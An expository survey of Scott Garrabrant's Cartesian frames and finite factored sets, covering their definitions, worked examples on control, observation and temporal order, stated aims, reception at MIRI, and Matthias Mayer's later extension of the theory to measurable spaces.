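# Cartesian frames and finite factored sets: what they have produced since 2020 and how they were received

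## The two frameworks in brief

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are two mathematical frameworks for describing agents, the options open to them, and the order in which facts about the world depend on one another. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, developed both. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment, with a rule that gives the outcome for every combination of what the two might do. A finite factored set is a finite collection of possibilities together with a list of questions whose answers together pick out exactly one possibility. The list determines which facts are more basic than others, and Garrabrant treats this order as a kind of time.

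Garrabrant set out Cartesian frames in a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems safe, in October and November 2020. He presented finite factored sets in a talk at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research centre, on 11 May 2021, and again for readers of the discussion site LessWrong on 23 May, according to the event notice *This Sunday 12pm PT: Scott Garrabrant on Finite Factored Sets*. Two papers followed in September 2021. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) introduced part of the first framework to philosophers, and *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gave the definitions and proofs of the second.

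MIRI (2021) announced the LessWrong talk as unveiling a "major new result", and ranked factored sets among its largest results to date in its 1 July newsletter (MIRI, 2021). MIRI employed Garrabrant, and it made both judgements within two months of the first talk, when hardly anyone else could have used the framework.

### Embedded agency and deconfusion

Standard models of rational action assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI outputs actions and receives observations and rewards. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

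A real agent, such as a person or a robot, is instead part of the world it acts on. It is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and is smaller than they are. It can reason about itself and change itself, and it has no well-defined input and output channels. Embedded agency is the problem of describing such agents.

Even the idea of a choice becomes hard to state. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To compare the two, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $5. The usual formula divides the probability of "this outcome, and I take the $5" by the probability of "I take the $5". Both are zero, so the result is undefined. The boundary between the agent and its environment can also be unclear. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, Demski and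 Garrabrant point out that whether the program decides for one robot or for both may depend on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". A model with the boundary already built in can't be used to compare the alternatives.

MIRI calls the aim of working on such puzzles deconfusion. It did not expect the work to produce software directly. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explained deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty, he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked out.

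Soares wrote that MIRI gets excited about a result because of how much deconfusion it brings, rather than the engineering power it directly enables. A framework could therefore succeed on MIRI's terms without anyone building anything with it. He conceded that the evidence for deconfusion was then mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. The infinity example also implies a test that outsiders can apply. Soares stresses that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, so other people should be able to pick up the concepts and reason better with them.

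### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's sequence *Cartesian Frames* describes a frame as a first-person perspective added on top of a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world a · e for each a in A and e in E. One can write it as a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and worlds as entries, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues call it a generalized decision matrix. The environment's "options" are the ways it might be, and the definition does not require it to have a mind or a goal.

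Take an agent that must decide whether to carry an umbrella, on a day that may turn out rainy or sunny. If it cannot see the weather first, it has two options:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Carry none | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

If it can look out of the window before deciding, it has four, because an option is now a whole policy:

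| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry one | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Both matrices have the same four possible worlds and the same weather. They differ only in their rows, and this difference is how the framework represents whether the agent sees the weather.

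A fact is represented by the set S of worlds in which it holds. The agent can force S if some row lies wholly inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies wholly outside it. A fact is controllable if the agent can do both. Both agents control whether they have an umbrella, and neither controls whether it rains. Only the agent with a window controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, because "only in rain" guarantees a match and "only in sun" rules one out.

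The framework has no sensors, so it defines observation in terms of choice. A fact S is observable if the agent can make its choice depend on S. More exactly, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent must also have an option whose result matches that of a₀ whenever it lies in S, and that of a₁ whenever it lies outside S. The second agent observes rain. For example, given "always" and "never", it also has "only in rain", which agrees with "always" when it rains and with "never" when it does not. The first agent has no such option, so it does not observe rain.

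No fact is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one option.

1. The agent can prevent S, so it has an option a₀ for which a₀ · e lies outside S. It can also force S, so it has an option a₁ for which a₁ · e lies inside S.
2. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that copies a₀ when its result lies in S and copies a₁ when its result lies outside S.
3. If a · e lies in S, then a · e equals a₀ · e, which lies outside S.
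4. If a · e lies outside S, then a · e equals a₁ · e, which lies inside S. Both cases are contradictory.

The proviso is there because a matrix with no columns satisfies every one of these conditions trivially.

The algebra reflects the familiar idea that if an agent could base its action on a fact the action itself settles, it could resolve to do the opposite of whatever it was going to do. The result also suggests a connection to time, since what an agent observes seems to come before its choice and what it controls seems to come after.

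Some consequences sound odd. If all four worlds are in a single column, with one row for each, the agent decides everything about the umbrella and the weather, and observes only what is certain or impossible. If they are in a single row, with one column for each, the agent has only one option and can't influence anything. Yet it observes everything, because every conditional policy is the same as that one option. "Observable" here means that the agent can condition its choice on something, which has little to do with whether it has looked.

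Control is also demanding. Suppose the second umbrella matrix had a third column, in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, so that all four rows in that column lead to the same world. The agent would then control nothing. It could no longer force "I have an umbrella", because the meteor world contains none. It could force "I have an umbrella or the meteor strikes", but it could not prevent that. It would still count as observing the meteor, because its options never differ when the meteor comes.

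Garrabrant and colleagues state that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, an older structure that mathematicians study mostly in category theory, the general theory of structures and the maps between them. Existing results about Chu spaces therefore apply to frames. Cartesian frames add an interpretation in terms of agents, and the questions about control and observation that come with it.

That older theory supplies ways to combine frames and to compare them. Two agents can form a team, and a large agent can split into smaller ones, as a corporation does into departments. Frames are compared using morphisms. A morphism from a frame with agent options A and environment options E to one with agent options B and environment options F is a pair of maps, g from A to B and h from F back to E. For every a in A and f in F, playing a against h(f) must give the same world as playing g(a) against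 f. In the umbrella case, there is a morphism from the agent without a window to the agent with one. It sends "carry an umbrella" to "always" and "carry none" to "never", and maps each kind of weather to itself. No morphism runs the other way, because "only in rain" has no counterpart among the first agent's rows. In this sense, the second agent can do everything the first can, and more.

### Finite factored sets

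The second framework begins with partitions. A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts, and one can read it as a question about an unknown element of the set, with the parts as the possible answers. *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), the transcript of the Topos talk, uses this reading throughout. For example, the question "what is the first bit?" divides the four two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. "What is the second bit?" divides them into {00, 10} and {01, 11}, and "do the bits match?" into {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

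A finite factored set is a finite set with a list of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. Every factor must have at least two parts. For example, first bit and second bit together factor the set of two-bit strings, because each of the four pairs of values gives exactly one string. First bit alone fails, because the value 0 leaves two strings. Adding a third partition, by whether the bits match, also fails, because no string has first bit 0, second bit 0 and bits that do not match. The factors work like coordinates, which can be set independently and together determine the element.

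The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. With "first bit" and "second bit" as factors, the histories are as follows.

| Question | History |
|---|---|
| What is the first bit? | {first bit} |
| What is the second bit? | {second bit} |
| Do the bits match? | {first bit, second bit} |

The last question needs both factors because either bit alone leaves one string that matches and one that does not.

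Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. "First bit" and "second bit" are orthogonal, while "do the bits match?" is orthogonal to neither. A question X is before a question Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains another factor. So "first bit" and "second bit" are both strictly before "do the bits match?", and neither bit is before the other.

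Garrabrant's larger example, the Game of Life, makes the word "before" easier to accept. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the questions "is this cell alive at the start?", one for each cell. The history of "is this cell alive after one step?" is a block of nine starting cells. After two steps the block has 25 cells, and after t steps it has (2t + 1)². A cell at one time is strictly before a cell at another time when it is earlier and near enough to influence it, as one would expect of time. Garrabrant compares histories to the past light cones of physics, the regions of space and time from which a signal could have reached a given event.

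This order does not always match ordinary time. In the discussion under the transcript, a commenter called cousin_it gave an example in which Bob opens ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on three envelopes and Bob's on ten, so by the definition her knowledge is strictly before his, although she learned it later and from him. The commenter suggested that the relation means something closer to "depends on fewer basic facts". Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of why he speaks of time rather than causality. He kept the definition because he considers Alice's knowledge to be nothing more than its information content. For readers who don't share that view, the commenter's description is the better one.

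The order also depends on the choice of factors, which the set itself does not determine. Garrabrant uses the same four strings in his paper, but with "first bit" and "do the bits match?" as the factors. Working out the second bit then requires both factors, so the first bit comes strictly before the second. A set of four elements has four factorizations, counting the one with a single factor that names the element. A set of eight has 1,681, and a set of 16 has more than 180 billion. Garrabrant remarked that a large Game of Life computation has "an obnoxious number of factorizations", each with its own definition of "before". Any claim that one thing comes before another is therefore relative to a factorization, unless something else, such as statistical data, narrows the choice.

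Probability supplies the link to data. A probability distribution factorizes over the factors if the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its answers, as when one produces the two bits by tossing two separate coins, fair or biased. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets states that two questions X and Y are orthogonal given a third question Z exactly when they are conditionally independent given Z under every distribution that factorizes in this way. In symbols, for all answers x, y and z to the three questions,

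P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z).

The left half of the statement concerns only which factors settle which questions, with no numbers involved. The right half concerns only probabilities.

The word "every" matters because two questions that are not orthogonal can still be independent under some distributions. If the second coin gives 1 with probability q, the bits match with probability q when the first bit is 1 and 1 − q when it is 0. The first bit therefore carries information about the match unless q = 1/2. With a fair second coin, the two probabilities are equal, and "first bit" and "do the bits match?" become independent by accident. Inferring orthogonality from independence in the data requires assuming that no such accident has occurred. This assumption is called general position.

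Orthogonality given a third question requires a version of history that works within each answer to that question, and this version has a more subtle definition. For example, the two bits are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given "do the bits match?", because if the bits are known to match, the first determines the second.

The theorem has a precedent in the work of Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs have variables as nodes and arrows from causes to effects. There too, a property of the graph's structure corresponds to conditional independence in all the distributions that fit the graph. Pearl starts from a given list of variables, whereas in a factored set every partition counts as a variable, so "do the bits match?" is as much a variable as "what is the first bit?".

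### How factored sets recast frames

Garrabrant said in episode 9 of the podcast AXRP (2021) that he came to factored sets because he was dissatisfied with frames. A frame is built around a function that takes an agent option and an environment option and returns a world. This assumes that the two options can vary independently, so that any agent option can be combined with any environment option. Garrabrant had set out to derive notions such as time from something more basic, but he was still taking this strong assumption for granted. Asking what this independence consists of led him to orthogonality.

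In the newer framework, the agent's choice and the state of the environment are two factors. Garrabrant defines a model of a set of worlds W as a factored set together with a function from its elements to W. Several elements may map to the same world, so a model can include structure that the worlds alone do not show. A model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame over W, except that it does not specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

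In the umbrella example, the translation turns the difference between the two agents, which appeared in the frames as missing or extra rows, into a difference in temporal order. For the agent without a window, the factors are its choice and the weather, with two answers each, and the four elements correspond to the four worlds. The history of "does the agent have an umbrella?" contains only the choice and the history of "is it raining?" only the weather, so the two questions are orthogonal. For the agent with a window, the factors are its policy (four answers) and the weather (two answers), which makes eight elements for the same four worlds. For example, the policies "always" and "only in rain", each paired with rain, are different elements that lead to the same world. The history of the umbrella question now contains both factors, while that of the rain question still contains only the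 weather, so rain is strictly before the umbrella.

Garrabrant extends the idea to an agent that acts as a member of a larger one. The model then has three factors, one representing the smaller agent and a pair that includes it representing the larger. He judged that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to. The comparison is short and has no proofs, and it appears in the part of the paper that he introduced as much more speculative than the rest. The Topos talk still listed a "Cartesian Frames Successor" under applications and future work.

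## What the frameworks were meant to deliver

Garrabrant published his aims for Cartesian frames in October and November 2020, and most of his aims for factored sets in May and June 2021. Some were his own goals, and others were suggestions for anyone interested. He seldom said what would count as success, so most of the criteria for judging it have to come from his descriptions of the problems.

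### Aims for Cartesian frames

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), posted on 22 October, Garrabrant wrote that he intended frames mainly to supersede the cybernetic agent model, in which an agent and an environment exchange actions and observations over time through a fixed channel. AIXI is an agent of this kind. He wanted to derive inputs, outputs and time from the structure of a frame instead of assuming them, so that they would depend less on where one draws the line around the agent. For example, a speaker's output could be the movements of the mouth or the words that come out. The choice matters less if one asks which facts the speaker can control, since these include facts about both the movements and the words.

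Garrabrant's own test for this aim was adoption. He would consider it a good outcome if a "decent-sized group" on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong found frames as natural to use as the older model. He also wanted collaborators and an "ecosystem" of people doing routine research within the framework. Frames could be adopted in this way without solving any problem that the older model leaves open.

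Another aim was to represent subagents. Game theory divides the world into separate players, so it has no good way to represent overlapping agents, such as a corporation and one of its departments. Garrabrant wanted a language for such cases and for an agent that has made a commitment and so has fewer options than its earlier self.

In their paper for philosophers, Garrabrant and colleagues expected this language to help address whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. A frame can treat the group as an agent with its own options, which can differ from those of its members. One can then apply the same standard, such as maximizing expected utility, to the group and to each member. Economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on group choice instead concerns how to combine individual preferences over one shared list of alternatives.

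The paper also raises a problem from the statistician Leonard Savage. People make decisions using a simplified description of their situation, and Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in that description is also the best in a more detailed one. Garrabrant and colleagues expected frames to be philosophically useful here, because morphisms and related maps connect the acts available at different levels of description. They wrote the paper to give philosophers tools for such questions and left most of the applications to their readers.

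Garrabrant compared the derivation of time to a problem about games. One can describe a game as a tree, which shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point, or as a table of complete strategies and their outcomes. Turning a tree into a table is easy, but Garrabrant wanted to recover the order of moves and the players' information from the table alone.

He made a start in the last post of the sequence, *Time in Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), on 11 November. In his example, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows, because he chooses a first digit and one of four rules for the third (always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit, or reverse it). He does not observe Zoe's digit under the definition of observability, because he can't make his first digit depend on it. Moving the first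 digit from Yosef's choice to the environment gives a new frame with 16 rows, one for each way of setting the third digit from the first two. In this frame he does observe Zoe's digit.

Garrabrant proved that over a series of such steps, what the agent controls can only shrink and what it observes can only grow. The modeller still has to supply the series by stating which facts are settled by each moment. Garrabrant wrote that much of what he wanted from frames was connected to time, and that he had "only really touched the surface" of it.

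He was more tentative about adding utilities and probabilities. In the launch post he wrote that one could "possibly later" add utilities and a description of how the agent really behaves. In a comment under the final post, he suggested a broader notion of observability, under which two agents could each choose a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's. This could bring game theory within the framework.

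In another comment, *Logical uncertainty*, he called the connection to that subject "a major open problem". Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. For example, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may still not know whether a particular large number is prime. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds. If the number is prime, it is prime in all of them, but the person still has to plan for both answers.

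Garrabrant had "erred on the side of inclusion" in these comments, and he warned that some of the directions might be dead ends or rest on false assumptions. One direction was to unify two ways an agent can come to observe more, by waiting and by describing the world more coarsely. A commenter replied by sketching an argument that the two differ. In the commenter's example, coarsening removes some possible outcomes from the frame, while moving part of the agent's choice into the environment keeps them all.

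The first test below is Garrabrant's own. The others are the least that would satisfy the stated aims.

| Promise | Test of delivery |
|---|---|
| Replace the cybernetic agent model (October 2020) | A decent-sized group on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong uses frames as readily as the older model |
| Represent subagents (October 2020) | Someone uses the definitions to answer a question about teams or commitments that older models cannot express |
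| Derive time (October and November 2020) | A method recovers the order of events from a frame, without a list of moments supplied in advance |
| Add utilities, and perhaps probabilities (October and November 2020) | An extension covers what agents should do, or lets them randomize, and yields results |
| Connect to logical uncertainty (November 2020) | A version of frames works for an agent that has not yet deduced everything that follows from its knowledge |
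| Help philosophers with group rationality and levels of description (September 2021) | Philosophers other than the three authors use frames to make progress on these questions |

### Aims for finite factored sets

By May 2021, the work centred on time. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (18 May 2021), a preamble to the factored sets sequence, Garrabrant wrote that for several years he had been trying to save the concept of time from the causal loops that appear in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second one containing $1,000. The player chooses after the predictor has acted, yet the choice seems to determine what is in the closed box. In another case, two programs can read each other's source code, and each cooperates because it can prove that the other will. Each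 program's cooperation then seems to cause the other's.

Garrabrant hoped to remove the loops through abstraction. An abstract model of the player's choice would come before the filling of the box, and the detailed physical act would come after it. Likewise, an abstract proof of cooperation would come before either program runs. He argued that Pearl's causal graphs handle this badly. A coarse description is a function of the detailed one, so an arrow that follows the function runs from detailed to coarse, which is the wrong direction for these examples. In a factored set, any factors that determine the detailed description also determine the coarse one, so the coarse description can never be strictly later.

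Garrabrant ended the Topos talk with 19 topics for future work under three headings: inference, infinity and embedded agency. He spent most of the talk on inference because it is "concrete and tangible" to say that one can infer more than Pearl from fewer assumptions. But he was most excited about embedded agency, and about using factored sets to model situations instead of inferring them from data. In June he told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) that he did not plan to work much with probability in future. Success at inference from data would therefore still leave open whether factored sets help with embedded agency.

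**Inference.** These topics include whether a computer can always work out which temporal orders follow from the data, how quickly it can do so, and what Garrabrant calls conceptual inference. Suppose an object has a digit, 0 or 1, and a colour, blue or green, each chosen independently at random. Describing the object by its digit and whether it is "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1, gives the same information as describing it by its digit and colour. But grueness depends on both the digit and the colour, so colour comes strictly before it, and the framework can identify colour as the more basic concept.

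When Filan asked how factored sets were relevant to AI risk, Garrabrant said the strongest case he could make was conceptual inference. Individual neurons in a trained network might resemble "grue", each mixing several of the concepts the network really uses. A theory of which concepts are basic could then help people work out what a system is optimizing for. He did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly.

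The fundamental theorem can fail when there are infinitely many factors. In an endless series of coin tosses, with one factor for each toss, the questions "are they all heads?" and "are they all tails?" both depend on every toss, so they are not orthogonal. But if the tosses are independent, at least one of the two outcomes has probability zero, and an event with probability zero is independent of every event. The questions are therefore independent under every distribution that factorizes. Some questions also have no history, because no smallest set of factors is sufficient to answer them. For example, one can answer "are there finitely many heads?" from all the tosses after the tenth, or from all those after the thousandth, and so on without end.

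Garrabrant suspected that the theorem would still hold for finitely many factors, even if each had infinitely many possible answers. He also hoped for an account of continuous time and saw a "non-trivial chance" of good applications in physics.

**Embedded agency.** Researchers often model agents with diagrams whose arrows represent causes or flows of information. Garrabrant wanted to replace these diagrams with factored sets, so that one model could contain both an agent and a coarser description of that agent. He considered abstraction a major bottleneck for embedded agency. His eight topics on embedded agency include a definition of what an embedded agent observes, the successor to Cartesian frames, and the unravelling of causal loops.

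In the interview he also proposed an extension to handle fair coins. General position rules out probabilities such as one half, although people often assign them. The extension would add rules about which factors, or which answers, are interchangeable, so that five tosses of the same coin would be five independent factors with identical probabilities. Of the extensions he listed for others, he thought he was most likely to work on this one himself.

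### Four open problems

In a comment on the talk's transcript, alkjash asked for problems in pure combinatorics. Garrabrant replied with four, which are much more precise than the headings in the talk.

The first is a computable bound on the size of models. Deducing that one question comes before another requires showing that it does in every factored set model that fits the data. If any model fits, infinitely many do, because one can always add structure that doesn't affect the observable worlds. Garrabrant treats two models as equivalent if they agree on which combinations of histories are empty. For a given number of worlds, there are then only finitely many kinds of model, so beyond some size, larger models add no new kinds. He asked for a way to compute an upper limit on that size, so that a program could check every model up to the limit and always finish.

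He also asked for a proof of the fundamental theorem for finitely many factors of any size, and for a program that does temporal inference efficiently on small examples. He said the programming task was "very intractable" by default and suspected it would need new combinatorial ideas.

The last problem concerns lists that state which questions are orthogonal given which others. Such a list is complete if it covers every combination, and consistent if some factored set model satisfies it. Garrabrant asked for axioms that pick out the consistent lists among the complete ones. He already knew that orthogonality obeys five rules, the compositional semigraphoid axioms, and asked whether these are enough. Under one of them, composition, if X is orthogonal to Y and to W, it is orthogonal to the two together. Statistical independence can break this rule. When two fair coins are flipped, whether they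 match is independent of each flip but determined by the two together.

| Promise | Test of delivery |
|---|---|
| Remove causal loops (May 2021) | A factored set model of Newcomb's problem, or of the two programs, gives a consistent order of events |
| Infer time from data (May 2021) | A working method recovers a known order from real or simulated data, including cases that Pearl's methods cannot settle |
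| Infer basic concepts (May and June 2021) | A method picks out the more basic variables from raw data, and people can check the result |
| Extend the theory to infinite sets (May 2021) | Definitions and a fundamental theorem cover infinite cases, and someone applies them to continuous time or physics |
| Model embedded agents (May 2021) | Researchers describe agents with factored sets where they would otherwise draw graphs, and learn something from it |
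| Allow for symmetries (June 2021) | A version of the theory handles fair coins and identical factors |
| Bound the size of models (2021 comments) | A proof gives a computable bound |
| Extend the theorem to finitely many infinite factors (2021 comments) | A proof |
| Automate small cases (2021 comments) | A program solves small examples in reasonable time |
| Axiomatize complete lists of orthogonality facts (2021 comments) | A proof that a stated set of axioms is sufficient, whether the five known rules or others |

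### Expectations at launch

In October, MIRI (2020) announced Cartesian frames as a new conceptual framework that Garrabrant had found valuable. In December, MIRI named frames as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work that year in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). The other was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. In the same update, Soares judged that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI added that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so the ranking covers only part of what MIRI was doing.

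MIRI praised factored sets more strongly the next year, but neither its *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) nor its *June 2021 Newsletter* (2021) gave reasons.

Garrabrant compared factored sets with Logical Induction, his 2016 work with colleagues on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In the preamble he called factored sets "roughly as technically interesting", and in the talk he said that by his personal aesthetics the subject was "about as exciting". Both remarks describe how interesting he found the mathematics, not how useful he expected it to be. He also told Filan that he found Logical Induction's reliance on time unsatisfying, saying "I don't know what time is yet".

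Garrabrant was less sure that the work would be useful. He said in the interview that he sometimes thinks his work on embedded agency won't be, and that he should do something else. At other times he finds that more practical questions depend on the same problems. He gave the example of researcher Evan Hubinger's work on myopia, the idea of an AI system that optimizes only locally and does not look far ahead. When Garrabrant tried to define myopia precisely, he found that he needed a better account of counterfactuals and of the boundary between an agent and its environment.

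## Extending the theory: infinite spaces and causal models

The fundamental theorem concerns which questions remain independent after one learns the answer to another. Much of the theory's technical content depends on Garrabrant's definition of history for that case. This definition also needs the most revision when the sets are infinite.

### Conditional history

Suppose one learns that the true element of a factored set lies in some subset E. To find out what a question X depends on within E, Garrabrant looks for sets of factors that meet two conditions:

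1. The answers to these factors settle X for every element of E.
2. Mixing never leads out of E. Take any two elements of E and build a third, which agrees with the first element on these factors and with the second element on all the others. This third element must also lie in E.

The history of X given E is the smallest set of factors that meets both conditions. If E is the whole set, the second condition holds automatically, because a factored set contains every combination of answers. The definition then reduces to the ordinary one.

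The eight three-bit strings can be factored with one factor for each bit. If one learns that all three bits are equal, only 000 and 111 remain, and these two strings make up E. For the question "what is the first bit?", the first factor alone meets the first condition but fails the second, because taking the first bit from 000 and the rest from 111 gives 011, which is not in E. Adding the second factor doesn't help, since taking the first two bits from 000 and the third from 111 gives 001, which is not in E either. Only the set of all three factors meets both conditions, so the history of the first bit has grown from one factor to three.

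Without the second condition, there would be no smallest set of factors that determines the first bit. Any one of the three bits now determines it, but the three one-factor sets share no factor, and the empty set determines nothing. The first bit could also count as depending only on itself, and the second only on itself, so the two would look orthogonal even though each now determines the other.

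Other pieces of information have different effects:

| What one learns | Strings left | History of the first bit | History of the third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight | {first} | {third} |
| The third bit is 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 | {first} | Empty |
| The first two bits match | 000, 001, 110, 111 | {first, second} | {third} |
| All three bits are equal | 000, 111 | {first, second, third} | {first, second, third} |

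Conditioning can shrink a history as well as enlarge it. Given the third bit, that bit's history is empty because its value is already fixed. Given only that the first two bits match, those two become dependent on each other but not on the third, so the first and third bits stay orthogonal.

Without prior information, adding factors to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, but with conditional history it may not. In the same row, given that the first two bits match, the third bit alone meets both conditions for "what is the third bit?". The first and third bits together do not, because taking those two bits from 000 and the second bit from 110 gives 010, in which the first two bits differ.

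Two questions X and Y are orthogonal given a question Z if, for each possible answer to Z, their histories given that answer share no factor. A question's history can vary with the answer. For example, let the factors be two bits and let Z be "are both bits 1?". If the answer is yes, only 11 remains, and the first bit has an empty history. If the answer is no, 00, 01 and 10 remain. Combining the first bit of 10 with the second bit of 01 gives 11, which is not among them, so the first bit's history contains both factors.

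### Where infinite sets cause trouble

Garrabrant had already found problems with infinitely many factors. For example, some questions about an endless series of coin tosses have no smallest sufficient set of factors. Continuous quantities can cause a further problem even with only two factors. Suppose Z is the question of what the exact temperature is. Each answer has probability zero, so one cannot condition on the answers one at a time in the usual way. Probability theory instead defines the conditional probabilities for all answers together, and leaves them arbitrary on any set of answers with total probability zero. Garrabrant limited his 2021 paper to finite sets. He noted that one can often extend the finite definitions in more than one way, and that choosing the most natural extension would require more theory.

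LessWrong's index of posts about Garrabrant's framework includes early work by others on the infinite case. The user Diffractor posted *Countably Factored Spaces* on 9 September 2021, two weeks before Garrabrant announced his paper on the site. Matthias Mayer followed in 2023 with *A counterexample for measurable factor spaces* (2 October), *A well-defined history in measurable factor spaces* (5 October) and *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* (12 November). A measurable space is a set with a list of the events that can have a probability, and is the standard setting for continuous quantities.

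*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) develops a counterexample, a definition of history and a theorem for this setting in full. The paper appeared in December 2024, and Mayer revised it in April 2025. Mayer also submitted a version as a master's thesis at the University of Bonn.

The counterexample shows that the mixing condition no longer guarantees independence. It has two factors, each with a continuum of answers, so the elements are points in a plane. In the relevant region, a question Z sorts the points into groups of four that form the corners of a rectangle. Every answer to Z satisfies the mixing condition, because combining the horizontal position of one corner with the vertical position of another always gives a corner of the same rectangle. By the finite definition, the two factors should therefore remain independent given the answer to Z.

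Under a uniform distribution, the factors are not independent given Z. A small range of answers to Z corresponds to four small patches, one at each corner of a rectangle. Three have the same area, and the fourth is smaller because the construction squeezes that part of the plane. For one choice of Mayer's constants, the four corners have conditional probabilities of 16/63, 16/63, 16/63 and 15/63. The left and bottom sides of the rectangle then each have probability 32/63. If the factors were independent, the bottom left corner would have probability (32/63)², or about 0.258, but it has 16/63, or about 0.254. One cannot detect this difference from the shape of what remains after learning Z.

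### History as a random set

Mayer replaces the mixing condition with a probabilistic one, which requires the chosen factors to be independent of all the others given Z. The two conditions are equivalent in the finite case. Mayer proves that if the new condition holds under a single reference distribution, it holds under every distribution that the theorem covers, so it doesn't have to be checked under each one.

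The theory also ignores every event that has probability zero under the reference distribution, which resolves the problem with the coin questions. In an endless series of fair tosses, the answer to "are there finitely many heads?" is no with probability one. The empty set of factors therefore determines the answer up to an event of probability zero, so the question's history is empty. "Are they all heads?" and "are they all tails?" have empty histories for the same reason. The last two questions are therefore orthogonal, which is consistent with their independence.

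The resulting theorem is narrower. It covers only distributions that keep the factors independent and give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference distribution. For finitely many factors with finitely many answers each, the second condition excludes nothing if the reference distribution is uniform. For an infinite sequence of fair coins, it is severe. If every coin instead lands heads with probability 0.6, the long-run share of heads is 0.6 with probability one. Fair coins give that event probability zero, so the theorem excludes this distribution. It still allows changes to the bias of any finite number of coins, or of all of them by amounts that shrink fast enough along the sequence.

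A history can vary with the answer to Z, and every individual answer may have probability zero, so Mayer defines the history for all answers together. It becomes a function that assigns a set of factors to each outcome, with the same set for outcomes that give the same answer to Z. In the two-bit example above, this function assigns the empty set to 11 and the set of both factors to the other three strings. Mayer calls such a function a random index set, where an index is the label of a factor.

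Two random index sets count as the same if, for each factor taken separately, the probability is zero that one set includes it and the other doesn't. The seemingly simpler requirement that the two sets be equal with probability one is too strict when there are uncountably many factors. Suppose there is a factor for every number from 0 to 1, and each factor takes a random value in the same range. The set containing only the factor whose label equals the value of factor 0 is never empty, but any particular factor belongs to it with probability zero. It therefore carries no information about any of them, and Mayer's definition rightly treats it as empty.

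Mayer then shows that if two random index sets meet both conditions, so does their intersection, and that the same holds for the intersection of an infinite descending chain of such sets. It follows that there is a smallest such set, unique up to events of probability zero, and this set is the history.

Mayer also addresses Garrabrant's worry about choosing among possible extensions, by listing four properties that a history should have:

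- It depends only on the answer to Z.
- Two histories are disjoint exactly when the questions are independent given Z under every distribution covered.
- A more detailed question never has a smaller history.
- Each label stays attached to its own factor, so that one cannot simply shuffle the labels.

The history is the largest function with all four properties, so those properties and a preference for the largest solution determine it uniquely.

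The reference distribution is still necessary, however. In the rectangle example, knowing Z makes the two factors dependent under the uniform distribution, so the history of the first factor contains both. Under a distribution that gives probability 1/4 to each corner of one rectangle, the two factors are independent given Z, so the history of the first factor contains only that factor. Such rectangles together cover the whole region. A history that worked for every distribution would therefore have to contain only one factor everywhere in the region and both factors almost everywhere in it, which is impossible.

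### Soundness and completeness

Mayer calls orthogonality "structural independence" because it comes from the structure of a distribution, not its exact numbers. The general theorem establishes both soundness (disjoint histories guarantee independence under every distribution covered) and completeness (independence under all these distributions guarantees disjoint histories).

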